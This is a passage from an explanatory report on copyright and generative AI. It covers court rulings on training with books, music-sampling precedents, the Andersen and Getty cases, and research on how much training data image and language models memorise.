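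Alsup excused the scanning of purchased books for a narrower reason. Anthropic had destroyed the paper books, so the number of copies stayed the same, and there was no evidence that it had given the scans to anyone outside the company. He compared this to recording a television programme to watch later, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1984. The reasoning would be much less help to a company that resold the paper books instead of destroying them.

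Anthropic asked Alsup to treat the pirated library as part of the training, arguing that it had copied the books for a single purpose and that a lawful final purpose justified the earlier steps. Alsup disagreed because the company planned to "store everything forever", whether or not it trained on the books. The library was therefore a separate use, and each download replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. He pointed out that Accolade had first bought Sega's games, and that courts had removed an "artificial hurdle" for companies in its position but had never given them an "artificial head start".

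Alsup went further than his decision required and doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. He said this was not about punishing bad faith, which is consistent with Leval's view that good faith is irrelevant to fair use.

The ruling gives authors less than it may seem to. If a company may train on any book it has bought, it owes the author nothing for the training, and the author earns nothing from the sale if the copy was second-hand. Damages for piracy can be far higher than the price of a book, and Anthropic later settled that part of the case. But a developer can avoid such damages in future by buying its books.

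### The comparison with human learning

Alsup supported his ruling on training by comparing a model to a person who reads. By his account, the authors themselves argued that training Claude was like using books to teach someone to read and write, and that they should be able to prevent it. He replied that authors have no right to stop anyone from using their books this way. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but charging them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". He later compared the authors' complaint to one about schoolchildren learning to write well.

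The comparison between software and a child is right about what a writer may take from a book. Someone who reads fifty thrillers and learns how to end a chapter has taken nothing that copyright protects. But the law on ideas and methods already establishes this without the comparison. The comparison is less useful on the disputed point, the copying. A reader's memory is not a "material object" of the kind that the Copyright Act calls a copy, while a developer makes many copies before training begins.

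The US Department of Justice gives an example of human learning that does involve copying. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argues that if training and outputs were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published anything. The example is a good one, and few people would want to sue a teenager for typing out a story. But Didion copied one author's stories for private study, and she could write only as many books as one person can. OpenAI copied vastly more, to build products that it says more than a billion people use.

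Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria raised a related objection in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He found for Meta on the evidence before him, but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model, unlike a writing lesson, can let one person produce countless competing works with very little effort. His objection concerns market harm, so it leaves open whether the learning itself is wrongful.

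Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* reports two other arguments from Meta's opponents in the same case. Ten professors of intellectual property said the company wanted "greater legal privileges than courts have ever granted human authors". A group of scientific publishers asked why anyone would buy a book again if learning from it excused the copying. Alsup's ruling addresses the publishers' concern, because he treated access to a book as something a learner may have to pay for. The professors' complaint is harder to dismiss, because a human student who photocopied a library of novels could not defend the copies merely by saying she had learned from them.

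Like Midjourney's version of the comparison, this one does not help developers defend outputs that repeat a work, because a person who has memorised a song still needs permission to perform it in a concert hall.

### The fight before Judge Stein

Judge Stein now has to decide how much of this applies to OpenAI. Thirteen writers, including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, are suing over 212 books. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that a separate group of five news organisations says OpenAI and Microsoft took 10.8 million articles. Both groups of plaintiffs and both companies filed motions on 4 September.

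The Authors Guild (2026) says its side wants Stein to rule that the two companies infringed by pirating books, by training on them, and by trading them with each other "as currency". The last allegation is important for the argument about hidden copies because a copy is harder to describe as a mere step inside a company's own process once the company has given it to another.

OpenAI replies that it trained on the books to derive statistical patterns that nobody owns. It quotes Leval's 2025 opinion in *Romanova*, the case about the woman with the snakes. Leval ruled against the copier for lack of a justification, but he included copying that provides valuable information "without allowing public access to the copy" among the justifications that courts had accepted. This helps OpenAI because the Second Circuit's decisions bind Stein, and *Romanova* is among its most recent on fair use. The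 question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as information the way a page number does.

OpenAI also wants Stein to treat its downloads from Library Genesis, a pirate library, as part of a single transformative use. Alsup rejected nearly the same argument. OpenAI says it used those files only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two older models. That may limit the damage to OpenAI if Stein agrees with Alsup.

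Both sides have also looked for outputs that repeat the books. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 with word-for-word or nearly word-for-word passages, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The authors found 31 in a sample of 108 million. These numbers suggest that few users receive passages from the plaintiffs' books. They are less informative about what the models retain, since most people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe or a cover letter don't prompt it to quote a novel. OpenAI's filters would also have blocked some passages. The authors' expert deliberately tried to extract text from the books with more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*.

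OpenAI's expert in the news case found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with its separate web-browsing feature, which fetches current articles for ChatGPT to discuss. The publishers argue that neither practice is fair, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

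OpenAI is right that these are different uses, but the difference may not always help it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein in a filing that training was probably fair but that reproducing fetched web pages in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). That follows from the older cases, because a chatbot that copies out part of a news article gives the reader the journalist's expression, much as TVEyes gave its clients the broadcasts.

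Stein accepted 56 outside briefs in November, including Wikimedia's. According to Hendrix, the record industry, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz are among those supporting the publishers and authors, while library associations, technology groups and the image-generation company Midjourney support OpenAI and Microsoft. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Majority of 'In Re*, counted 52 briefs and found that most supported the copyright owners. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that supported its position.

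The clearest disagreement about precedent is between Sag and the Copyright Alliance. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) supports neither party but takes the view that training was highly transformative. Sag argues that *Sega*, *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* all express the principle that technical copying that communicates no original expression to a new audience is fair unless it causes significant market harm. He thinks *Bartz* merely applied that principle to a new technology. The Copyright Alliance says that each decision depended on its own facts, and that OpenAI is trying to draw "categorical holdings" from them that they do not contain.

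Sag better explains why those defendants won. Judges dealing with very different technologies kept asking what the public received, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But the Alliance is right that the principle does not decide the OpenAI case by itself. Google's search tool could show a reader which page of a novel mentioned dragons, but it could not write a new novel. *Sega* is the closest older case, because the hidden copying led to new creative works that competed with the originals. Even there, Accolade used the copying only to learn how to make its games run, and it created the games itself.

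Sag's principle also allows for some of the plaintiffs' complaints. Alsup treated the piracy as a separate use, but Sag would consider it under market harm, and he accepts that lawful access to the works may matter there. He would judge whether training was transformative by the outputs a model gives "under realistic conditions". That favours the count of ordinary conversations over the 5.3 million prompts, but it also means that, unlike the government, he does not think training can be judged without looking at outputs.

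Stein must follow *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*, because they come from the appeals court above him, but he is free to disagree with *Sega*, *iParadigms* and *Bartz*. The parties in the authors' case have filed their last briefs, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein had not scheduled a hearing as of 24 November, and he had not ruled by early December.

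## How small a fragment may be taken without permission

Most of the passages that OpenAI's expert found ChatGPT repeating from the authors' books were 32 words or shorter. A novel may run to 150,000 words, so OpenAI could argue that copying such a passage is de minimis, the American legal term for copying too little to infringe. A defendant who can show this does not need a fair use defense. Many of the leading cases are about music sampling, where a producer might copy as little as a fraction of a second of sound.

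### Two copyrights in one record

A record usually contains two copyrighted works. The composition is the notes and words the songwriter wrote, and the sound recording is the particular sounds the performers and engineers captured. A singer who records a new version of "Yesterday" uses the composition but not the Beatles' recording. A producer who copies two seconds of the Beatles' record uses the recording and perhaps the composition.

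Congress gave sound recordings their own federal copyright only in 1971, and made it narrower than the songwriter's. The owner of a recording can stop people from copying its actual sounds, but not from imitating them, however closely. A band that wants the guitar sound on an old record may recreate it in the studio, though it may need the songwriter's permission for the notes.

### "Thou shalt not steal"

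In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991), one of the first sampling decisions, the Southern District of New York did not consider how much had been taken. The rapper Biz Markie had used three words and part of the music from Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Judge Kevin Duffy did not state the sample's length, which the Los Angeles Times' *Songwriter Wins Large Settlement in Rap Suit* (1992) put at 20 seconds. He began his opinion with the commandment against stealing, granted an injunction, and referred the defendants to federal prosecutors.

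Duffy thought the only real issue was who owned the copyrights. He found it most persuasive that Markie's lawyers had asked for a licence, because he thought nobody would offer to pay for a work without a valid copyright. But people also ask permission to avoid a lawsuit, as 2 Live Crew did before winning in the Supreme Court. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised the decision for setting a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent. The outcome is easier to defend than the opinion, because 20 seconds of a hit song would be hard to call trivial.

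### Three notes on a flute

The jazz flautist James Newton composed "Choir" in 1978. He later licensed the rights in his recording to the label ECM for $5,000 but kept the rights to the composition. In 1992 the Beastie Boys paid ECM $1,000 to sample the recording but did not get a licence from Newton for the composition. They took six seconds, in which he sings three notes (C, D flat, C) over a C held on the flute, and looped the sample more than forty times across versions of "Pass the Mic".

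In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the Beastie Boys' copying of three notes over a held C from Newton's composition was de minimis. The group had licensed the recording, from which it sampled six seconds, but not the composition. Newton's experts testified about his unusual technique, such as the way he altered the flute's tone with his breath, but this did not help him because the technique was part of the licensed recording. The three-note sequence appears only once in the score, the sample made up about two per cent of the recording, and the Beastie Boys' expert called the sequence a common building block.

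They also explained that a court measures a taking by how large and important the copied part is in the plaintiff's work, regardless of how much of the defendant's work it makes up. The forty repetitions therefore did not count against the Beastie Boys. By the same reasoning, a band that copied an entire chorus could not excuse itself by including it in a two-hour album.

### "Get a license or do not sample"

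In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the de minimis rule to samples of sound recordings. "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", by George Clinton and the Funkadelics, opens with a four-second guitar riff. The rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'" uses a two-second sample of the riff, lowered in pitch and looped in five places for about seven seconds each time. The song later appeared in a film, and the company that claimed to own the Funkadelics recording sued the film's producer.

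The trial judge found that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source without being told. The appeals judges said they would have agreed with him under the usual test. But they held that the test does not apply to digital sampling of a recording, and told producers: "Get a license or do not sample."

The judges relied mainly on the Copyright Act, which says that the rights of a recording's owner do not reach a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". They inferred that those rights do reach a recording that includes any of the old sounds. They also thought a clear rule would save money, since the plaintiffs' original complaint had turned into 476 separate lawsuits. In their view, the option of replaying a riff in the studio would keep licence prices down. Their last reason was that sampling is always deliberate,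 while a composer may copy a tune unknowingly.

The argument about price is stronger for a plain guitar riff than for a James Brown shout, which a session singer can't really replace. The rule is also less absolute than it sounds, because the court left the trial judge free to consider fair use.

### A quarter of a second of horns

The next major case concerned a much smaller sample. The owner of the dance track "Love Break" alleged that the producer Shep Pettibone had copied a single 0.23-second blast of horns from the track into Madonna's "Vogue". The defendants disputed this, but the judges assumed it was true. According to the owner, Pettibone filtered out the other instruments, raised the pitch, trimmed the chord and added effects. The horns occur five or six times in "Vogue", underneath many other sounds.

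Judge Susan Graber, who had dissented in *Newton*, wrote the majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). After listening to the records, she and one colleague concluded that no reasonable juror could find that an average audience would recognise the sample. The copyright owner's expert had first said that Pettibone copied two different horn parts, and changed his mind only after hearing the separate tracks.

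Graber then rejected *Bridgeport*'s reading of the Act. She reasoned that the Act can deny owners any rights over wholly independent recordings without giving them rights over every other recording, just as rain makes grass wet but grass can also be wet on a dry day because someone watered it. A congressional report on the provision also described infringement as reproducing "all or any substantial portion" of the sounds.

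Judge Barry Silverman dissented, arguing that a thief cannot defend himself by pointing out how little he took, and that the defendants had wanted horns and taken someone else's. He has a fair point that the sample was valuable to Pettibone, because it saved him from hiring horn players even if few listeners noticed it. But copyright protects expression, not the cost of producing it, and Graber's reading of the Act is more convincing.

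The judge who wrote the opinion in *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* acknowledged that it created a conflict between two federal appeals courts. The Supreme Court had not resolved the conflict as of 2026, according to Musicologize's reference page on the case. The same unlicensed sample might therefore be lawful in Los Angeles, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and infringing in Nashville, which is in the Sixth.

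### Kraftwerk's two seconds

European courts have been hearing a dispute over a two-second sample for more than twenty years. The German producer Moses Pelham and a co-writer took a rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) and looped it in "Nur mir", a 1997 song performed by Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued mainly as the recording's producers, who have a separate right under EU law that protects their investment in making a record. They also pointed out that Pelham could have recorded the rhythm himself, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026), a case summary.

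The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has ruled on the dispute twice. In the first ruling, *Pelham I*, it held that a producer can forbid even a very short sample unless the new record contains it in a form "unrecognisable to the ear", according to its press release *Sampling without authorisation can infringe a phonogram producer’s rights* (2019). The court did not specify whose ear it meant. If recognition by a Kraftwerk fan is enough, the rule is stricter than the American test in *Salsoul*, which depends on what an average audience would recognise.

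Germany introduced an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche in June 2021, and its Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what pastiche covers. The answer came on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II*. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, sets out the test in four parts, following the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz:

1. The new work evokes an existing one.
2. It is noticeably different from that work.
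3. It uses characteristic elements of the work that copyright protects.
4. It engages with the work in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such.

The dialogue may be a tribute, an open imitation of style, a joke or a criticism, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026). The pastiche exception does not cover every creative reuse, and it excludes plagiarism and concealed imitation. Nobody has to prove what the artist intended, as long as a person familiar with the earlier work can recognise the pastiche. An affidavit like the one Koons gave in *Blanch* would therefore matter much less in Europe.

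Under the two rulings together, a sampler is safe if nobody can recognise the source, and may also be safe if a knowledgeable listener can hear both the source and what the new song does with it. The risk is greatest when listeners recognise the sample but hear no engagement with it. Artists therefore have a reason either to disguise a sample completely or to make both the sample and their engagement with it easy to hear.

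*Pelham II* also gives artists more room to copy obscure sources than the French judges did when they refused Koons the parody exception. For pastiche, only someone who already knows the copied photograph needs to understand the reference, although Koons would still have to show a dialogue with it.

The court left the final decision on "Nur mir" to the German judges. A Hamburg court had found that the song uses the rhythm at a slower tempo and in a different genre while still alluding to the original, and that it neither imitates Kraftwerk's style nor makes fun of it. De Vroey and Verbaenen (2026), in *CJEU Clarifies the Pastiche Exception for Musical Sampling*, ask whether moving a fragment into a new setting is enough to count as a dialogue. If it is, the exception could cover much ordinary sampling. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, most sampling artists will probably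 still need licences either way, partly because distributors usually require artists to confirm that they have cleared the rights.

### One generated song under four rules

Suppose a user asks a music generator for a slow funk song. The result contains a two-second guitar phrase that many listeners recognise from a 1978 record. The user has never heard the record, but the developer trained the model on it.

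Before applying the rules on recordings, a court would have to decide whether anyone had copied the recorded sounds, because a generator computes new audio rather than pasting in a piece of the old record as a sampler does. The provider would argue that the generated phrase is an imitation, which American law allows. The record's owner would reply that the Copyright Act covers copies that "indirectly recapture the actual sounds", and that a model which has memorised a recording is not like a guitarist who has listened to it.

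*Bridgeport* and *Salsoul* do not settle this, because both cases concerned actual sounds copied from a record. The owner would probably have a good case if the phrase reproduced even the tape hiss of the original, while the provider would have a good case if the phrase had the same notes on a cleaner guitar.

Suppose the court decides that the phrase does copy the recording. The four rules then give different answers:

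- Under *Bridgeport*, the phrase infringes even if nobody recognises it, and the defendant needs fair use. But the Sixth Circuit limited its ruling to digital sampling and relied partly on the fact that samplers know what they are taking. This user did not know.
- Under *Salsoul*, the phrase is not de minimis if an average audience would recognise it. If only a few record collectors would notice, it probably is.
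- Under *Pelham I*, the phrase infringes because it is recognisable to the ear, despite its length.
- Under *Pelham II*, the song could still be lawful as a pastiche, but this one probably is not. It is noticeably different from the 1978 record and may evoke it, but a song about a missed train has no apparent dialogue with it.

If the court decides instead that the generator only imitated the recording, the songwriter may still have a claim over the composition. Under *Newton*, the court must then compare the fragment with the original composition. Two seconds could be substantial if they contain the hook the whole song depends on, but three ordinary notes that occur once probably would not be.

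These rules are all fairly easy to apply to outputs, because a judge can play the two songs one after the other. With a different prompt, the output might also have a better claim to pastiche. If the user asked for the clanging rhythm of "Metall auf Metall" as a lullaby, someone who knew Kraftwerk could recognize the humor in using factory noise to rock a baby to sleep.

### When a generated work might be a pastiche

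Migliore reports that Guadamuz thinks the definition of pastiche in *Pelham II* is broad enough to cover much of what generative systems produce. She agrees that some outputs could qualify, and gives the example of the pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that users made with ChatGPT in 2025. Many such pictures need no exception, because they borrow only a style. The pastiche exception becomes relevant when a picture also contains protected elements, such as a recognisable character. A user who puts that character in a scene that plays on the original film might have a defence.

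A word-for-word passage that a model has memorised would almost certainly not count as pastiche, since it is neither noticeably different from the original nor in dialogue with it. Accidental resemblances are harder to judge because the artist's intention does not matter, so a user could in theory make a pastiche of a work she has never seen. Migliore points out that users have no control over the training data, and that the court seems to have assumed a human creator. It would be strange to say that the missed-train song is in dialogue with a record the user had never heard, even if a listener perceived such a dialogue.

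Migliore expects many of the limits on pastiche to come from the EU's "three-step test", under which copyright exceptions apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The court did not mention this test in *Pelham II*. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* suggests that the court built some limits into its definition of pastiche by requiring an objective justification for the use. Migliore argues that large-scale commercial outputs could still fail the test if they replace the original works in their markets. One user's Kraftwerk lullaby is unlikely to do that, but a service that sells thousands of them might.

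The model's developer has much more trouble claiming pastiche for the training itself. The exception covers creations that evoke particular works and openly engage with them. A file of weights evokes nothing to a person looking at it, and a training copy of "Metall auf Metall" only reproduces the song. Nobody could recognise a particular work if the developer claimed that the finished model engages with all of music. The objective test doesn't help either, because it still requires a creation in which someone can recognise the pastiche. Developers in Europe rely mainly on separate exceptions for data mining.

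### Why a small contribution is not a small taking

Under *Newton*, whether a developer's copying is de minimis depends on how much of the song it copied, which is usually all of it. Developers sometimes argue that any one work contributes almost nothing to a model, since one song may make up only a ten-millionth of the training data for a music generator that learns from ten million songs. But the other 9,999,999 songs are irrelevant, just as the forty loops were for the Beastie Boys. Ross's similar argument about its share of Westlaw's headnotes failed for much the same reason.

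A developer could make a better argument from *Salsoul*. Graber reasoned that if the public does not recognise the taking, the copier has not benefited from the artist's expression. Listeners to an ordinary generated song cannot recognise most of the ten million songs the model was trained on, so by this reasoning the developer has taken too little from them to infringe.

But Graber was discussing what remained of "Love Break" in the finished record, and did not have to consider complete copies made along the way. If Pettibone had copied the whole track onto a studio computer and used none of it in "Vogue", a court could not judge that copy by the average audience's reaction to "Vogue". Anyone who played a file from the training collection would recognise the song at once. Graber's reasoning about benefit also applies poorly to training, since a developer may gain from the quality of a recording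 even if no listener can identify it in the output. The argument that nobody hears the training copies therefore belongs in the fair use analysis, where a court can weigh it against the reasons for copying and the harm to the market.

The amount taken could matter more for the finished weights. If the model has retained, and can reproduce, only two seconds of a four-minute song, the developer could argue that the weights contain a trivial part of the song, even though the training files contained all of it. The owner could reply, as in *Newton*, that those two seconds are the most important part. Both sides would need evidence of what the model has retained.

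## Whether a trained model is a collage of its training data

Courts have dealt with collages for decades, so these cases would be simpler if a trained model were a collage of its training data. Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, made that claim in January 2023, when they sued the companies behind several image generators. They called the products a "21st-Century Collage Tool", according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. Their main target was Stability AI's model Stable Diffusion. The artists said that it stored compressed copies of their pictures and that everything it produced was a derivative work based on those copies, as The Art Newspaper (2023) reported.

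### The artists' case so far

In an initial ruling in October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the federal trial court in San Francisco found the claims "defective in numerous respects" and let only one proceed, that Stability AI had infringed by copying pictures to train its model. He doubted that every output must be an infringing derivative work just because the training pictures were protected, according to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. But he allowed the artists to amend their complaint.

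The artists did better in August 2024, when Orrick found two of their theories plausible, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. Under the "model theory", the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in an altered form. Under the "distribution theory", giving someone the model amounts to giving them the works. Orrick said both depend on whether the works are present in the model in some form, and that he would return to this once the parties had gathered evidence. He also let the artists argue that Stability AI had induced others to infringe, as the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) noted.

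An answer from the court is still some way off. Eight artists are now suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027. It will address whether he can decide the case without a trial and whether the eight may represent other artists. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he did not expect to allow more delays. He has not set a trial date.

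The artists could win even if the court rejects their collage argument, because the companies copied the pictures for training regardless of what the finished model contains. Accepting the argument would not guarantee the artists a win either. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books and still found the training to be fair use.

### What makes something a collage

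A collage contains pieces of its sources. A viewer can point to the newspaper in Picasso's *Guitar, Newspaper, Glass and Bottle*, and removing it would leave a gap. The same is true of the legs from Andrea Blanch's photograph in Koons's *Niagara*.

Copyright law has no special rule for collages. Picasso may not have copied anything, since he glued down the actual newspaper, but Koons copied the magazine when he scanned it, so he needed a defence. The legal result depends on how much protected expression the new work retains, and an artist who repaints a photograph by hand can retain as much as one who cuts it out and pastes it.

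A trained model can be compared with a collage using two tests. The first, which researchers call extraction, is whether anyone can recover a recognisable piece of a particular training work from the model. The second, which they call attribution, is whether leaving that work out of the training data would change what the model produces. A collage passes both tests, but a model may pass one and not the other.

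### Learning to remove noise

Stable Diffusion learns by guessing what noise the training program has added to a picture. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the formula for the mixture:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* runs from 1, where the picture is untouched, down to 0, where only noise remains. At *a* = 0.64, for example, the program adds 0.8 times the picture to 0.6 times the noise. Training reduces the model's error, measured as the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.

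When there is only a little noise, the model can guess well from general regularities, such as the smoothness of skies and the straightness of table edges. When there is almost nothing but noise, it has little information except the caption. For "a dog on a beach", the best guess is a blur of the many dogs on beaches in the training set. But if a caption always accompanied the same picture, and the model trained on that picture hundreds of times, the best guess is that picture.

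So the same training process can produce general knowledge or a copy. A model that reduced its error on the training pictures to the mathematical minimum could generate only those pictures, because its predictions would always lead back to one of them. Actual models produce new pictures because they don't reach that minimum.

### Twenty-two bytes for each picture

The most common reply to the collage claim is that the training pictures would not fit in the model. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues studied has 890 million weights, and they put its training set at 160 million pictures, which works out to about 5.6 weights per picture. If each weight takes four bytes, that is about 22 bytes per picture, enough to store the sentence "A cat on a windowsill." If each weight takes two bytes, it is about 11. An uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with one byte for each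 of three colours, takes 786,432 bytes.

No compression method could shrink ordinary pictures by a factor of 35,000 and still recover them all. This rules out the broadest form of the artists' original claim, that the model holds a usable copy of every training image.

An average of 22 bytes per training picture doesn't rule out copies of some artists' pictures, because the model's capacity may not be divided equally. At four bytes per weight, the file is about 3.6 gigabytes. It could hold about 70,000 ordinary compressed pictures of 50 kilobytes each if it held nothing else. Those would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the training pictures, and the average would still be 22 bytes.

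### Pictures that came back

To find such pictures, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training set and generated 500 images from each caption. A model that is making up a new picture usually gives a different result each time, so they looked for captions that kept producing almost the same image and compared those images with the originals.

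"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" found almost exact copies of 94 training pictures among 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion, using a measure of the difference between pixels. Checking the likeliest candidates by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the training pictures tested. The researchers had chosen those pictures because they were repeated in the training set, which makes memorisation more likely. Most of the 109 had appeared at least a hundred times. When the researchers tested the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they recovered none.

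The result does not fully carry over to other models. Imagen, a larger Google model that had trained for longer on fewer pictures, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures and three of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once. The study is also almost four years old and tested a version of Stable Diffusion that is long out of date. Still, it shows that the companies were also wrong to claim, in the first version of their defence, that such models only ever learn general patterns.

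This evidence only helps the artists in *Andersen* to a limited extent. More than half of the recovered pictures were photographs of people, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters. Only about a tenth were other art or graphics. An illustrator's drawing is unlikely to be among them if it appeared on one website, but it might be if it became a popular internet joke.

The researchers also counted only near-copies. The model could produce a recognisable image of Barack Obama that matched none of the training photographs of him. They did not count that image, and a copyright court probably wouldn't either, since no photographer owns his face. But a court could find that an output infringes even if it is much further from the original than their measure allowed, and by that standard their count is too low.

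### Almost all of one novel and almost none of another

The best evidence about text comes from language models whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, since revised with work from 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 such models on 200 books from the pirate collection Books3. They moved through each book a few characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the book's next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

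A one-in-a-thousand chance is very hard to reach by luck. A model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 tries, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.005. As a check, the researchers tested books published after the models had been trained and found no memorised passages apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of those novels, the most likely passage had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion.

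Most models had memorised very little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. The model could regenerate the whole Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from only its first few words. For about 43 per cent of that book, the model had at least a 50 per cent chance of continuing a passage exactly.

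Averages hide the memorisation of individual books. Only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3 met the test for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B. A lawyer for Meta could truthfully cite that figure even though the model contained a whole novel by Orwell. Models also retain different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two Chinese models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent.

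The authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* differ widely in how much of their work the models had memorised. None of the models had memorised more than 0.4 per cent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

These figures are minimums, because a longer prompt can bring out more. The researchers found about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly four fifths with 800-token prompts. So when a test finds nothing, the book may be absent from the model or the test may have been too weak. Still, some books yielded little even with long prompts, and a model is far too small to hold its whole training set.

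As developers often say, a model's weights hold only statistical relationships between tokens. But if those relationships make each next word of *1984* nearly certain, they are specific enough to rebuild the book, much as the numbers in a music file are specific enough to rebuild a song. Someone can then perceive the book with the help of a machine, which is the test under the Copyright Act.

### Leaving a painter out

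Attribution is harder to measure, because the reliable way to learn what a model would have done without a picture is to train it again without that picture. Doing this for every picture in a large collection would take far too much computing. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided retraining by building each generator from several smaller models trained on different, overlapping parts of the collection. To remove a picture, they switched off every smaller model that had been trained on it. They divided the collection so that each of the other pictures was still covered by at least one remaining model.

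They then generated an image, removed one picture or one artist at a time, and generated the image again from the same starting noise. They measured how far the image depended on one source by the largest change that any single removal caused. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, they found that the more images a generator was trained on, the less any one removal changed the result.

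In one example, a generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work from the training data, the image changed a great deal. In another example, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and the image hardly changed when they removed all of Jones's work.

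The researchers found the same decline when they trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, which suggests that the unusual design did not cause it. They also found it when they removed the same share of the collection every time, so it does not appear to come from one picture being a smaller share of a larger collection.

By this test, most outputs of a large image generator are unlike collages. Removing Cariou's photograph from one of Prince's canvases would change the canvas. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a university account of the work, Gifford concludes from this test that these models "are not simply copying what they are fed", which bears on whether the law treats their outputs as derivative works.

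That conclusion goes too far, because removing sources one at a time can miss copying from many of them together. Thousands of pictures by hundreds of artists show Superman. Removing any one picture, or any one artist's work, would barely change a generated image of Superman, which would still copy a protected character. The same problem arises when a photograph appears in the training set a hundred times, since removing one copy leaves 99. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their method concerns single sources, and that even very large models occasionally produce near-copies.

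If a picture was in the training set, the developer had "access" to it, meaning a chance to copy it, so it is hard to see why they also suggest that an output nobody can trace might refute access. Their finding is better evidence on the next question, whether a resemblance between the output and the picture came from copying or coincidence. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other ways to decide that, because attribution will probably fail for the models people care about. Whether the finding extends to language models is unknown.

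The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent. The collage comparison holds for works a model has memorised, such as *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B, because the model still contains a large, recognisable part of the original. It fails for most other works, because nobody has been able to extract them, and in the one experiment that could remove them, the results barely changed. A model trained on millions of works can therefore be a copy of a few of them, while the rest have only a faint statistical influence on it.

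### A London court looks for a copy

Two European courts ruled on this within days of each other in November 2025, and seemed to disagree. In the first case, the photograph agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain, and it also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. That left a claim about importing the finished model. British law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

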